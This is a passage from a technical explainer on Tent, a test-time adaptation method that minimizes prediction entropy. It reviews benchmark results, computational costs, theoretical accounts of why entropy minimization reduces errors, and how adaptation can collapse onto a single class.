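A hard pseudo-label has the strongest effect where the model is least sure, which is also where the label is most likely to be wrong. Implementations therefore often ignore predictions below a confidence threshold, as Wang and colleagues did in their comparison. Entropy minimization gives little weight to nearly undecided predictions even without a threshold. Soft pseudo-labels, which keep the full probabilities, would have no effect if the model used its current output as a fixed target, because every derivative would be $p_k-p_k=0$.

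Recomputing the statistics alone amounts to Tent without the gradient step on entropy. The difference in error between the two methods therefore measures what the gradient step adds, which is why Guha Majumdar and Saha use recomputed statistics as a baseline.

Wang and colleagues also compared a network's features for images with Gaussian noise to its features for the clean originals. Recomputing the statistics moved the noisy features closer to the clean ones. Tent moved them further from the clean features but closer to those of a model optimized with the true labels of the noisy images. The gradient step thus seems to fit the model to the new inputs rather than restore the features it had on clean images.

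### Results from 2020 and a later repetition

On ImageNet-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities, Tent had an error of 44.0% online, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics in the same setup. Offline adaptation lowered it to 42.3%. The best competing methods at the time changed how the model was trained. Training with adversarial noise gave 50.2%, and adding images in artificial styles reduced this to 47.4%. Tent set a new record with an ordinary ResNet-50 and did not increase the error on clean images.

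On the CIFAR sets, Wang and colleagues used only the highest severity and adapted offline. They could include methods that need the source data, because these datasets are small:

| Method | Needs source data | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | no | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial domain adaptation | yes | 18.3 | 38.9 |
| Self-supervised domain adaptation | yes | 16.7 | 47.0 |
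| Test-time training | yes | 17.5 | 45.0 |
| Recomputed statistics | no | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Hard pseudo-labels | no | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| Tent | no | 14.3 | 37.3 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C came from the statistics, which removed 23.5 points of error. The gradient step removed another 3.0.

Tent was also tested on shifts between digit datasets. Without adaptation, a classifier trained on house numbers (the SVHN dataset) misread 18.2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Recomputing the normalization statistics lowered the error to 15.7%. Tent lowered it to 10.0% after one pass and, when run offline, to 8.2% after ten passes and 6.5% after a hundred. Tent helped less on MNIST-M, which has color images of handwritten digits. One pass lowered the error from 39.7% to 37.0%, while self-supervised domain adaptation, which uses the source data, reached 22.2%.

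In the opposite direction, Tent raised the SVHN error of a classifier trained on the plain digits of MNIST from 71.3% to 79.8%. Self-supervised domain adaptation reduced the original error to 38.7%, so the images did contain information that another method could use. Tent probably mostly reinforced mistakes, because more than two thirds of the initial predictions were wrong. But Tent does not always fail when the initial error is high.

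Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, repeated the ImageNet-C comparison only at the highest severity, where ResNet-50 classifies 18.2% of the images correctly. Recomputed statistics raised accuracy to 31.7% and Tent to 42.9%. The gradient step therefore added 11.2 points, nearly twice the 5.9 that Wang and colleagues measured over all severities. On defocus blur, recomputed statistics lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1%, while Tent raised it to 27.7%.

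Other methods have since surpassed Tent's record. In the same 2026 experiments, the most accurate method reached 49.1%, and several others that build on entropy minimization also did better than Tent. Wang and colleagues themselves found no gain from Tent on ImageNet-V2 or CIFAR-10.1, a similar set of newly collected CIFAR-style images.

### Which parameters to adapt

Wang and colleagues tested Tent by adapting different sets of parameters. When they adapted $\gamma$ and $\beta$ but kept the source statistics, errors rose, in some cases to the level of recomputed statistics alone or of pseudo-labeling. The gradient step therefore works best when the statistics are also recomputed. Adapting only the last layer helped at first, but further optimization made the results worse. Adapting all the weights never improved on the unadapted model.

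Updating more parameters did help on VisDA-C, a benchmark that trains a classifier on rendered 3D models of objects and tests it on real images. Tent reduced the error from 56.1% to 45.6% when it updated $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and to 39.6% when it updated every layer except the final classifier. Keeping the classifier fixed may have prevented the failure seen when all the weights were updated, but the experiments used different datasets and do not isolate this factor. Wang and colleagues concluded that the best choice of parameters depends on the architecture, the loss and the tuning, and that a larger shift in the data may call for updating more of them.

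To check whether $\gamma$ and $\beta$ merely fit the particular images used for adaptation, they also adapted the model on corrupted training images and measured its error on separate test images. The error on CIFAR-100-C was 34.2%, lower than the 37.3% from adapting on the test images, because the training set is larger. With equal numbers of images, the two errors differed by less than 0.1 points. The adjustments therefore carry over to new images with the same corruption.

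Tent also worked on other architectures without new tuning. Two of the networks tested use self-attention, which lets each part of an image draw on other parts. Recomputed statistics gave these networks errors of 39.7% and 31.8% on CIFAR-100-C, and Tent lowered them to 36.7% and 29.2%. Tent can also be used for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, so one image supplies a batch of predictions. Wang and colleagues trained a model on street scenes from a video game and tested it on real ones. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 28.8% without adaptation, 31.4% with recomputed statistics and 35.8% with Tent. Running Tent on each image separately for ten steps gave 36.4%.

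### Memory, time and energy

Changing under 1% of the parameters doesn't reduce the extra computation in proportion, because the gradient for a $\gamma$ near the input has to pass through every later layer. The software must also store many intermediate activations for this backward pass, so memory use grows with the batch size and can far exceed the size of the model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this on three small devices, using CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The table gives time and energy per batch of 50 images for a compact Wide-ResNet trained with AugMix:

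| Device | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra96 board (processor only) | 3.58 s, 4.47 J | 3.95 s, 4.93 J | 13.35 s, 14.35 J |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | about 2 s, 5.04 J | 2.59 s, 5.95 J | 7.97 s, 19.12 J |
| Jetson Xavier NX (GPU) | 0.10 s, 1.02 J | 0.31 s, 2.96 J | 0.82 s, 7.96 J |
| Error on all devices | 18.26% | 15.21% | 12.37% |

On the two devices without a graphics processor, recomputing the statistics gave about half of Tent's improvement with a small fraction of its overhead. A larger network, ResNeXt, ran out of memory on the Ultra96 board, which has 2 GB. The model takes up only 26 MB, but Tent needed 3.12 GB for a batch of 100 images and 5.1 GB for 200.

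Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, measured Tent's time and memory use on a vision transformer with weights and activations reduced to six bits. With batches of 64 on a desktop graphics card, Tent took 1.9 times as long per image as the unadapted model and raised peak memory from 1,601 to 9,159 MB. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory, Tent failed at this batch size. It fit with batches of 16, using about 3,300 MB compared with 909 MB for the unadapted model. The software that runs these compressed models normally doesn't compute gradients, so Cha and colleagues had to add an approximation.

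The memory ratio varies with the model and the measurement method. Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) found in *BoTTA* that peak memory on a Raspberry Pi for SHOT, another gradient-based method, was only 1.08 times that of the unadapted model.

Almost all of the time Tent adds comes after the prediction, so it mainly delays the next batch. On a desktop graphics card, Sreeram and colleagues measured 38.7 milliseconds per batch of 64 for an unadapted ResNet-50 and 97.1 for Tent, whose predictions were ready after 41.1.

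This delay can cancel the gain in accuracy. When batches arrived as fast as the unadapted model could process them, Tent handled only 41% of them. Counting missed batches as errors, its accuracy was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted model and 30.8% for the model with recomputed statistics. When a batch arrived only every 113 milliseconds, Tent kept up and reached its full accuracy of 42.9%.

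Adapting the model briefly and then freezing it reduces computation, but Tent needs enough data for this to work. Danilowski and colleagues adapted a ResNet-26 to part of CIFAR-10-C and then tested the frozen model. Tent brought no improvement with 512 images or fewer, but with 8,192 it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 26.9% to 46.2%.

Freezing the model too early can reduce its accuracy to chance. Sreeram and colleagues allowed Tent one second of extra computation, enough to adapt on 18 of 781 batches, and accuracy on the remaining images fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They traced such failures to discarding the source statistics, which left the frozen model with running averages from only a few batches. When they let ETA, a later variant of Tent, keep its source statistics, its accuracy on impulse noise under the same limit rose from 0.5% to 22.7%.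 With eight seconds of extra computation, standard Tent reached 40.6% over the whole stream, close to its result without a limit.

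## Why lower entropy can mean fewer errors

Entropy is computed without the true labels, so it isn't obvious why lowering it should correct mistakes. The usual argument has three premises:

- Confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones.
- Raising confidence changes features that all images share, because each scale and shift parameter acts on every image.
- This shared change carries wrongly classified images across the decision boundary to the correct side.

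*WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives a shorter motivation, that many shifts mainly reduce a model's confidence without changing its predicted class. That may be true of many images, but restoring confidence in an unchanged prediction corrects no errors. A full explanation of Tent's accuracy gains must also include the shared change and its effect on misclassified images.

### A two-class example

For example, suppose a classifier has a single activation $a$ and the logit $z=2a$, and predicts class A if $z$ is negative and class B if $z$ is positive. On the source data, images of class A have activations of −2.1, −1.5 and −0.9, and images of class B have 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1. A corruption then adds 1 to every activation. The activations are now −1.1, −0.5 and 0.1 for class A and 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 for class B, so the classifier misclassifies the class A image at 0.1.

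If $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the probability of class B, the derivative of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p\,(1-p).$$

| Activation | True class | Logit $z$ | Probability of B | $dH/dz$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | A | −2.2 | 0.100 | +0.198 |
| −0.5 | A | −1.0 | 0.269 | +0.197 |
| 0.1 | A | 0.2 | 0.550 | −0.050 |
| 1.9 | B | 3.8 | 0.978 | −0.081 |
| 2.5 | B | 5.0 | 0.993 | −0.033 |
| 3.1 | B | 6.2 | 0.998 | −0.013 |
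| Sum | | | | +0.218 |

If the misclassified image were the only one, its negative derivative would make gradient descent move it to the right, further into the wrong class. But the shift parameter $\beta$ adds the same amount to all six activations, so the direction of the update depends on the sum of their derivatives. That sum is about +0.22, so gradient descent moves every image to the left.

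Since $z=2a$, the derivative with respect to $\beta$ is twice the sum, or 0.435. A step with a learning rate of 0.25 lowers $\beta$ by 0.11. This moves the misclassified image's activation from 0.1 to −0.01 and corrects the prediction. Further small steps keep lowering $\beta$ until it reaches −1, where the derivatives cancel and all six activations are back at their source values. The mean entropy has then fallen from 0.29 to 0.23.

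The sum points left because moderately confident predictions have the largest entropy gradients, and here those are the predictions for the two correctly classified images of class A. If the corruption causes a larger shift, the sum can change sign, and the step then makes the classifier worse.

Recomputing the mean would also fix this example, because the corruption is a pure shift and the two classes are equally frequent. The example shows only how an entropy step can correct an image whose own gradient points the wrong way.

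### Adapting on misclassified images alone

In the example, only correct predictions push the model in the right direction. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested whether Tent also depends on correct predictions. They split the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise of middle severity into one set for adaptation and another for measuring accuracy. From copies of the adaptation set, they removed every image whose true class was among the model's $k$ most probable classes, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 50. They then ran Tent for 1,000 steps on each copy.

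| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in accuracy on separate images (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 |
| True class ranked first | 10.50 |
| True class ranked in the top ten | 7.88 |

With $k=1$, removing 45% of the images left an adaptation set in which every prediction was initially wrong, yet Tent kept most of its benefit. Press and colleagues could also remove many of the images with the lowest initial entropy, where the model was most confident, with little loss.

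This weakens the premise that confident predictions are more often right as an explanation for Tent's success, because the gain doesn't depend on starting from correct predictions. The premise still describes the model accurately in the same data. The correctly classified images had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set, which implies about 3.65 for the misclassified ones.

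Adapting on images that the model got wrong improved its predictions on other images. This strengthens the premise about shared features, because the improvement could happen only through parameters that the model uses for both sets of images.

The two-class example cannot account for this result. If only the misclassified image remained, descent would push it further into the wrong class. With a thousand classes, descent can raise the true class along with the leading wrong class, because it raises every logit whose class has a probability above $e^{-H}$, which is about 0.026 at an entropy of 3.65. This becomes less likely when the true class ranks below tenth, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gain of 7.88 points. Another possible explanation is that the noise distorts the features of all images in similar ways, so an update that sharpens wrong predictions also removes part of the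 distortion.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also found that Tent's advantage over the two other methods in their CIFAR-10-C study was largest under the noisiest and most severe conditions. Initial predictions are least reliable under these conditions, but there are also more errors to correct.

### Boundaries in sparse regions

An older argument relies on how the data are arranged rather than on how accurate individual predictions are. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) proposed entropy as a training objective for datasets in which only some examples have labels. Predictions are uncertain near the decision boundary, so a boundary through a dense group of examples produces high average entropy. Moving the boundary into a sparse region lowers that average. If each class forms its own group, the sparse region lies between the classes, and the boundary with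 the lowest entropy also separates them well.

This "if" is called the cluster assumption, and Chapelle and Zien, in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, considered it the key to learning from partly labeled data. Grandvalet and Bengio explain that without an assumption like this about how inputs relate to labels, the likelihood of a classifier doesn't depend on the unlabeled examples, so they carry no information about where the boundary should be.

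Their method maximizes the log-likelihood of the labeled examples minus $\lambda$ times the entropy on the unlabeled ones. They tested it on pairs of normally distributed classes in 50 dimensions, varying the overlap between classes and the amount of data. The average error was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% when they ignored the unlabeled examples and 10.4% when they had all the labels. Unlabeled examples helped most when the classes overlapped little.

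In another test, Grandvalet and Bengio broke the cluster assumption by drawing the true boundary through the middle of both groups. Entropy minimization did no harm, because cross-validation on the labeled examples set $\lambda$ close to zero. Tent lacks this safeguard because it has no labeled examples.

A very flexible classifier could also lower entropy with a boundary that winds between individual examples, regardless of where the classes lie. Grandvalet and Bengio prevented this by penalizing abrupt changes in the classifier's output. Tent updates only scale and shift parameters, which probably serves a similar purpose. It also leaves the final classification layer unchanged, so it moves the images' features relative to the boundary instead of moving the boundary.

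Even when the boundary is in the right place, entropy doesn't determine which side belongs to which class. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) states in a lemma for two classes that reversing the sign of a logit leaves the entropy unchanged. Two models that are equally confident but assign opposite labels to some of the images therefore have the same loss. Whether the shared change moves images to the correct side depends on where the source model starts and which changes its parameters allow.

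### Clusters that tighten and then drift

Researchers can measure the changes that the cluster argument predicts. Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps and tracked the images' embeddings, the feature vectors that the network computes before its final layer. They used three collections of corrupted images and limited the analysis to 16 broad classes because many of ImageNet's thousand classes closely resemble each other.

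At intervals they grouped the embeddings into 16 clusters and took two measurements. The silhouette score compares each embedding's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so it rises as clusters become tighter and further apart. For the shift distance, they matched each cluster center to a class, then averaged the distances between the centers and their classes' mean embeddings on clean ImageNet images.

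Accuracy first rose and later fell. The silhouette score increased in both phases in more than 98% of cases, so tighter clusters alone do not mean fewer errors. The shift distance, however, barely changed and sometimes shrank while accuracy rose, then grew considerably while accuracy fell. The change in accuracy correlated with the change in silhouette score in the first phase (0.70) and with the change in shift distance in the second (−0.79).

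Drift could plausibly cause the errors, though these correlations do not prove it. The final layer still divides the feature space as it did on the source data. While the target clusters stay near the source classes, pulling a stray image toward the center of its cluster tends to bring it into the correct region. Once whole clusters have moved away, the boundaries no longer fit them.

Press and colleagues compare the process to expectation-maximization, a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and recomputing the clusters. In Tent, the forward pass makes the assignments, the gradient step updates the model, and the source model supplies the starting clusters. Unlike ordinary expectation-maximization, Tent also changes the features it is clustering, so the points can drift. In a small simulation with movable points, good starting centers led to the correct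 groups, while displaced ones produced clusters that looked good at first but later mixed the classes.

The second phase does not occur on every dataset. In earlier work, Press and colleagues found that Tent kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images.

Press and colleagues also used the clustering account to estimate a model's accuracy without labels. The less clearly a dataset's embeddings cluster at the start, the more predictions adaptation should change. They adapted a model for 1,000 steps and counted how many of 1,000 predictions changed, giving more weight to those that had been confident. They then converted this count into an estimated accuracy using a curve fitted on other datasets. Over 23 datasets, the estimate was off by 5.75 percentage points on average, compared with 8.17 for the next best method. On ImageNet-C, however, the next best method was more accurate,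 with an average error of 2.23 points against 4.79. Their approach also worked poorly on CIFAR-10, where at most five predictions changed per dataset.

### Entropy as the counterpart of cross-entropy

Many loss functions reward confident predictions, and the arguments about clusters aren't specific to entropy. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) searched for the best loss by experiment. They used a small neural network as the adaptation loss, which maps a prediction's logits to a number. In each round, they updated a CIFAR-10 classifier by one step on this loss, then used labeled corrupted images to adjust the loss network so that the updated classifier would make fewer errors. They trained the loss network on the four corruptions that the benchmark reserves for tuning and tested it on the other fifteen.

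The learned loss gave an error of 12.35%, compared with 13.14% for Tent. When Goyal and colleagues plotted it against a single logit, the curve closely matched a rescaled entropy, $\alpha H(\text{softmax}(h/T))$, where $h$ is the vector of logits, $\alpha$ scales the loss and the temperature $T$ divides the logits. Minimizing this fitted entropy directly gave an error of 12.32%. The search could have produced almost any function of the logits, but the loss it found was essentially Tent's objective with a different temperature.

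The learned function had the same shape with other architectures, corruptions and datasets. Its shape changed only when the source classifier was trained with a different loss. For a classifier trained with squared loss, the learned function looked like a negative square and gave an error of 13.48%, against 14.57% for entropy.

Goyal and colleagues explain this pattern with convex conjugates. Many training losses for logits $h$ and a label vector $y$ have the form

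$$L(h,y)=f(h)-y^\top h.$$

For cross-entropy, $f(h)=\ln\sum_i e^{h_i}$. For squared loss, $f(h)=\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$, apart from a constant. Suppose the network is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss on each training example. By the definition of the convex conjugate $f^*$, this lowest value is

$$\min_h\{f(h)-y^\top h\}=-f^*(y).$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $h$ is zero, which means $\nabla f(h)=y$. A well-trained model's own output thus reveals the label, and $\nabla f(h)$ can replace $y$:

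$$L_{\text{conj}}(h)=-f^*(\nabla f(h))=f(h)-\nabla f(h)^\top h.$$

This loss needs no labels. For cross-entropy, $\nabla f(h)$ is the vector of softmax probabilities $p$. Since $h_i=\ln p_i+f(h)$, the loss becomes

$$f(h)-\sum_i p_i\bigl(\ln p_i+f(h)\bigr)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is the prediction entropy. For squared loss, $\nabla f(h)=h$, so the result is $\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2-\lVert h\rVert^2=-\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$, the negative square that the experiment found.

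Goyal and colleagues call $\nabla f(h)$ a conjugate pseudo-label. Because it changes with the logits during a step, it avoids the zero gradient of a fixed soft pseudo-label.

*Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) splits entropy into the same two terms and examines each one's effect. Gradient descent on $-p^\top h$ pushes predictions toward the leading class. The derivative of $f(h)$ with respect to each logit is that class's probability, so descent on $f(h)$ lowers all the logits, the leading one most, which limits the growth in confidence.

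The conjugate argument also implies that entropy should lose its advantage for models trained with a different loss. For models trained with PolyLoss, a modification of cross-entropy, the matching conjugate loss gave an error of 36.83% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 38.23% for entropy, both with tuned temperatures. On the transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits, the errors were 10.73% and 14.28%. For models trained with ordinary cross-entropy, tuning the temperature alone lowered the error of entropy minimization on CIFAR-100-C from 41.15% to 36.10%, slightly better than the competing losses. But Goyal and colleagues chose the temperature using labeled corrupted images, which a deployed model wouldn't have.

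The derivation approximates the supervised loss only near the optimal model, so it relies on the strong assumption that the source model is already close to optimal on the target data. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the true class is the second. The supervised loss is $-\ln 0.01\approx4.6$, but the entropy is 0.11, so the label-free loss is a poor approximation and minimizing it strengthens the mistake. Goyal and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't settle which adaptation loss is optimal or why. The assumption of a near-optimal source model is also hard to reconcile with the gains that Press and colleagues obtained from wrong predictions alone.

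### Proofs for simple models

Two mathematical studies replace this assumption with explicit conditions on the data. In *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang and Wibisono (2022) consider two equally frequent classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, with inputs $x=y\mu+\sigma\xi$. The class centers are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and $\xi$ is normally distributed noise of the same size in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, and its error is lowest when $w$ points along $\mu$. They assume the source model is better than chance, which means that $w^\top\mu>0$.

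For squared loss, the conjugate loss is $-\tfrac12(w^\top x)^2$. Averaged over unlimited unlabeled data, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$w\leftarrow(1+\eta\sigma^2)\,w+\eta\,(\mu^\top w)\,\mu.$$

The part of $w$ perpendicular to $\mu$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta\sigma^2$, and the part along $\mu$ grows by $1+\eta\sigma^2+\eta\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Their ratio therefore increases at every step by

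$$1+\frac{\eta\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{1+\eta\sigma^2}.$$

With $\lVert\mu\rVert=\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the factor is about 1.09. A classifier that starts 84 degrees from $\mu$ has an initial error of 46.0%, barely better than guessing. After 50 steps, it is 7 degrees from $\mu$ and its error is 16.1%, close to the minimum of 15.9%.

The update turns $w$ toward the direction in which the data vary most. In this model that direction is $\mu$, because the noise varies equally in all directions. If the images varied more in some irrelevant property, such as brightness, the update would turn $w$ toward that property instead. If the source model were worse than chance, the update would turn $w$ toward $-\mu$, where nearly every confident prediction is wrong.

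Wang and Wibisono also prove that hard pseudo-labels with squared loss fail to align $w$ with $\mu$. Their proof assumes no noise, so every input lies exactly at $\mu$ or $-\mu$ and any classifier better than chance already makes no errors. The proof therefore shows that the method doesn't find the best direction, but it doesn't show that accuracy suffers. For logistic loss, whose conjugate is the two-class entropy, they prove that gradient descent approaches the right direction at a rate only logarithmic in the number of steps, again assuming no noise. They leave problems with more than two classes open.

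In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), Chen, Wei and colleagues study a different kind of shift, where a spurious feature such as color correlates with the label in the source data but not in the target data. They prove that entropy minimization removes a linear classifier's reliance on this feature under two main conditions: the true signal separates the classes well, and the source model is reasonably accurate on the target data without relying too much on the spurious feature. They rescale the weights to a fixed length after each step so that the classifier cannot reduce entropy merely by enlarging all its logits.

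On the target data, the spurious feature, color, acts as random noise added to the logit. Suppose the signal contributes a logit of 4 and color adds or subtracts 2. The logit is then 2 or 6, with an average entropy of 0.19, whereas without color it would be 4, with an entropy of 0.09. Removing the noise lowers the entropy here because the entropy curve is convex far from the boundary. At the boundary, where the signal contributes nothing, color moves the logit from 0 to 2 or −2 and lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.37, so gradient descent increases the reliance on color.

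Entropy minimization succeeds only if images far from the decision boundary have more influence on the update than images near it. High initial accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which most predictions are correct but so confident that their gradients are almost zero. The few images with uncertain predictions then determine the update, which increases the classifier's reliance on a spurious feature.

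Chen and colleagues checked the theory on neural networks. In one experiment, the colors of digits matched their class 95% of the time in the training set but were random in the target data. Entropy minimization raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When colors matched 97% of the time in training, the source model relied more on color, and entropy minimization lowered its target accuracy from 72% to 67%. In a version with two classes, more than 90% of test images changed in the way the theory predicts. On photographs of faces in which hair color had matched gender during training, accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, but they continued to train on labeled source data at the same time.

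Entropy minimization can work even when initial accuracy is far below the 72% at which it failed. In the ImageNet-C tests by Sreeram and colleagues, Tent more than doubled the accuracy of a model that started at 18.2%. The kind of error probably matters more than initial accuracy. The color-based mistakes all followed the same misleading rule, so making those predictions more confident reinforced the rule, while noise may scatter mistakes over many classes without such a pattern.

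### When the entropy gradient agrees with the supervised one

Theory from 2026 replaces the question of how many predictions are right with a more direct one: does a step that lowers entropy also lower the supervised loss? *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measures this with

$$\tilde\alpha=\frac{\langle\nabla\ell_{\text{ent}},\nabla\ell_{\text{ce}}\rangle}{\lVert\nabla\ell_{\text{ce}}\rVert^2},$$

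where $\ell_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy and $\ell_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy with the true labels. If $\tilde\alpha$ is positive, a small enough step on entropy also reduces the supervised loss.

In the two-class example, the entropy derivatives sum to 0.218 and the derivatives of the supervised loss, computed with the true labels, sum to 0.888, so $\tilde\alpha$ is about 0.25. For the misclassified image alone, the entropy derivative is −0.050 and the supervised derivative is 0.550, so $\tilde\alpha$ is about −0.09. Whether an update helps therefore depends on the combined entropy gradient of the batch, which can be aligned with the supervised gradient even when the gradients for some images are not.

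The paper's measurements follow the same pattern. The alignment was positive on every standard benchmark tested, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions of each dataset, with average gains of 14% to 23%. Gains were larger where the alignment was larger. When images of the same class arrived close together, the alignment fell. In the most extreme case it became negative, Tent improved accuracy on none of the corruptions, and accuracy dropped by 12.65%. Computing $\tilde\alpha$ requires the true labels, so it can explain a success or failure afterwards but cannot predict failures during deployment, when those labels are unavailable.

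The alignment also depends on the model. *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares the two gradients in networks that have had whole structures removed to save memory and computation. As more of the network was removed, the alignment weakened and in some cases became negative. Accuracy collapsed both when gradients nearly vanished and when they stayed large but pointed in a harmful direction. For SAR, a later method based on entropy minimization, the alignment on a harder shift was negative even at 1% compression, so the loss itself is the likely cause.

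## How entropy minimization can collapse onto one class

An entropy minimization step in the wrong direction usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Many such steps can lead to collapse, where the adapted model assigns nearly all inputs to one or a few classes regardless of their content. On a balanced test set, a model that always predicts the same class is right 0.1% of the time with a thousand classes and 50% of the time with two. Low accuracy alone doesn't prove collapse, because the errors may be spread over many classes. The models that Sreeram and colleagues froze too early also scored 0.1%, but we can't tell whether they had collapsed without counting their predictions per class.

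Collapse also differs from overconfidence. Doubling every logit makes a model more confident without changing its predicted classes. Marginal entropy, the entropy of the average prediction, distinguishes the two. Suppose a classifier for a thousand equally frequent classes assigns nearly all probability to a single class for each image. Its marginal entropy is close to $\ln 1000\approx6.91$ if it predicts all classes equally often, and close to zero if it has collapsed onto one class. Tent minimizes only the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is near zero in both cases.

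Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that a running average of accuracy can hide a late collapse, because a model may classify several thousand images well before it starts predicting only one class. In their medical experiments, they therefore test the final model on a fifth of the target images, held out from adaptation.

### A perfect score without looking at the image

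Prediction entropy is lowest, at zero, when a model puts all the probability on one class. A model that picks the same class for every image can therefore score as well as one that is certain and correct about every image. With $N$ images and $C$ classes, there are $C^N$ ways to assign one certain answer to each image, and all of them have zero entropy. A softmax model can get arbitrarily close to zero but not reach it, because its probabilities never quite reach one.

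The constant answer is also easy to produce with scale and shift parameters. In a typical vision transformer, the last normalization layer sits directly before the classifier. Setting its $\gamma$ to zero gives every image the same features, and a suitable $\beta$ then makes one class as probable as desired.

That such a minimum exists doesn't mean that gradient descent will reach it. The earlier two-class example, with the logit $z=2a$, shows how much depends on the starting point. A corruption that added 1 to every activation $a$ left one of six images misclassified, and entropy descent undid the shift. Suppose a more severe corruption adds 2:

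| Activation | True class | Logit $z$ | Probability of B | $dH/dz$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | A | −0.2 | 0.450 | +0.050 |
| 0.5 | A | 1.0 | 0.731 | −0.197 |
| 1.1 | A | 2.2 | 0.900 | −0.198 |
| 2.9 | B | 5.8 | 0.997 | −0.017 |
| 3.5 | B | 7.0 | 0.999 | −0.006 |
| 4.1 | B | 8.2 | 1.000 | −0.002 |
| Sum | | | | −0.371 |

The moderately confident predictions still contribute most of the sum, but they are now incorrect. The derivative with respect to $\beta$ is twice the sum, or −0.74, so a step with a learning rate of 0.25 raises $\beta$ by 0.19. This moves the last correctly classified image of class A across the boundary, from −0.1 to 0.09. All six logits are then positive, so every derivative is negative and each further step raises $\beta$ again. The mean entropy falls from 0.27 toward zero, below the 0.23 that the classifier had on the source data. Restoring the source positions would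 have reached only a local minimum of the entropy.

The outcome changes at a shift of about 1.4. At a shift of 1.45, the classifier initially gets five of the six images right, but entropy descent still ends with all six in class B, so collapse can occur despite high initial accuracy.

Recomputing the mean would again remove the whole shift, but most of the experiments below use networks with group or layer normalization, which have no batch statistics to recompute.

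### Skewed predictions before the first update

In the severe case, the classifier assigned five of six images to class B before any adaptation. This is prediction bias, a mismatch between how often a model predicts a class and how often the class occurs. Nielen and colleagues argue that such bias is the root cause of collapse. The distribution shift creates the bias, and entropy minimization amplifies it.

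They compared predictions before and after adaptation for ResNet-50 models with group normalization. One set of models detects tumors in small patches of tissue images from five hospitals, which differ in their stains, scanners and laboratory procedures. The others classify ImageNet-C images. The table gives the share of images in the most affected class:

| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
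|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Under fog, the unadapted model already classified a quarter of all images as geysers, perhaps because fog resembles the steam around them. Adaptation then moved nearly all the other images into that class. At hospital 5, 50.4% of the patches contained a tumor, but the unadapted model labeled only 15.0% as tumors, so it missed at least 70% of the tumor patches before adaptation and all of them afterward.

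Nielen and colleagues explain the collapse by where the images lie in feature space. The shift moves part of one class across the decision boundary and into the cluster of another. Because neighboring images receive similar gradients and Tent leaves the boundary in place, entropy minimization tightens the whole merged group on the wrong side. The model then assigns more images to the dominant class, so the next step starts with a stronger bias toward it. Press and colleagues had observed clusters drifting away during long adaptation, but Nielen and colleagues find that the problem starts before adaptation begins.

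Bias alone doesn't lead to collapse. When the model moved from hospital 2 to hospital 4, it overpredicted normal tissue by 13 percentage points, and entropy minimization corrected most of the error. In the two-class example with a shift of 1, the classifier puts four of six images in class B, and descent also restores the balance. There seems to be a tipping point, but four selected cases aren't enough to locate it, and it probably differs between models and shifts.

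### Giving every predicted class equal weight

An intervention provides stronger evidence than these before-and-after counts. If the collapse happens because most of the gradient comes from images assigned to the dominant class, reducing that class's influence on the gradient should prevent the collapse.

Let $\hat y(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for image $x$, and let $q_k$ be the share of images it assigns to class $k$. The distribution of images factors into

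$$p(x)=p(x\mid\hat y(x))\;q_{\hat y(x)}.$$

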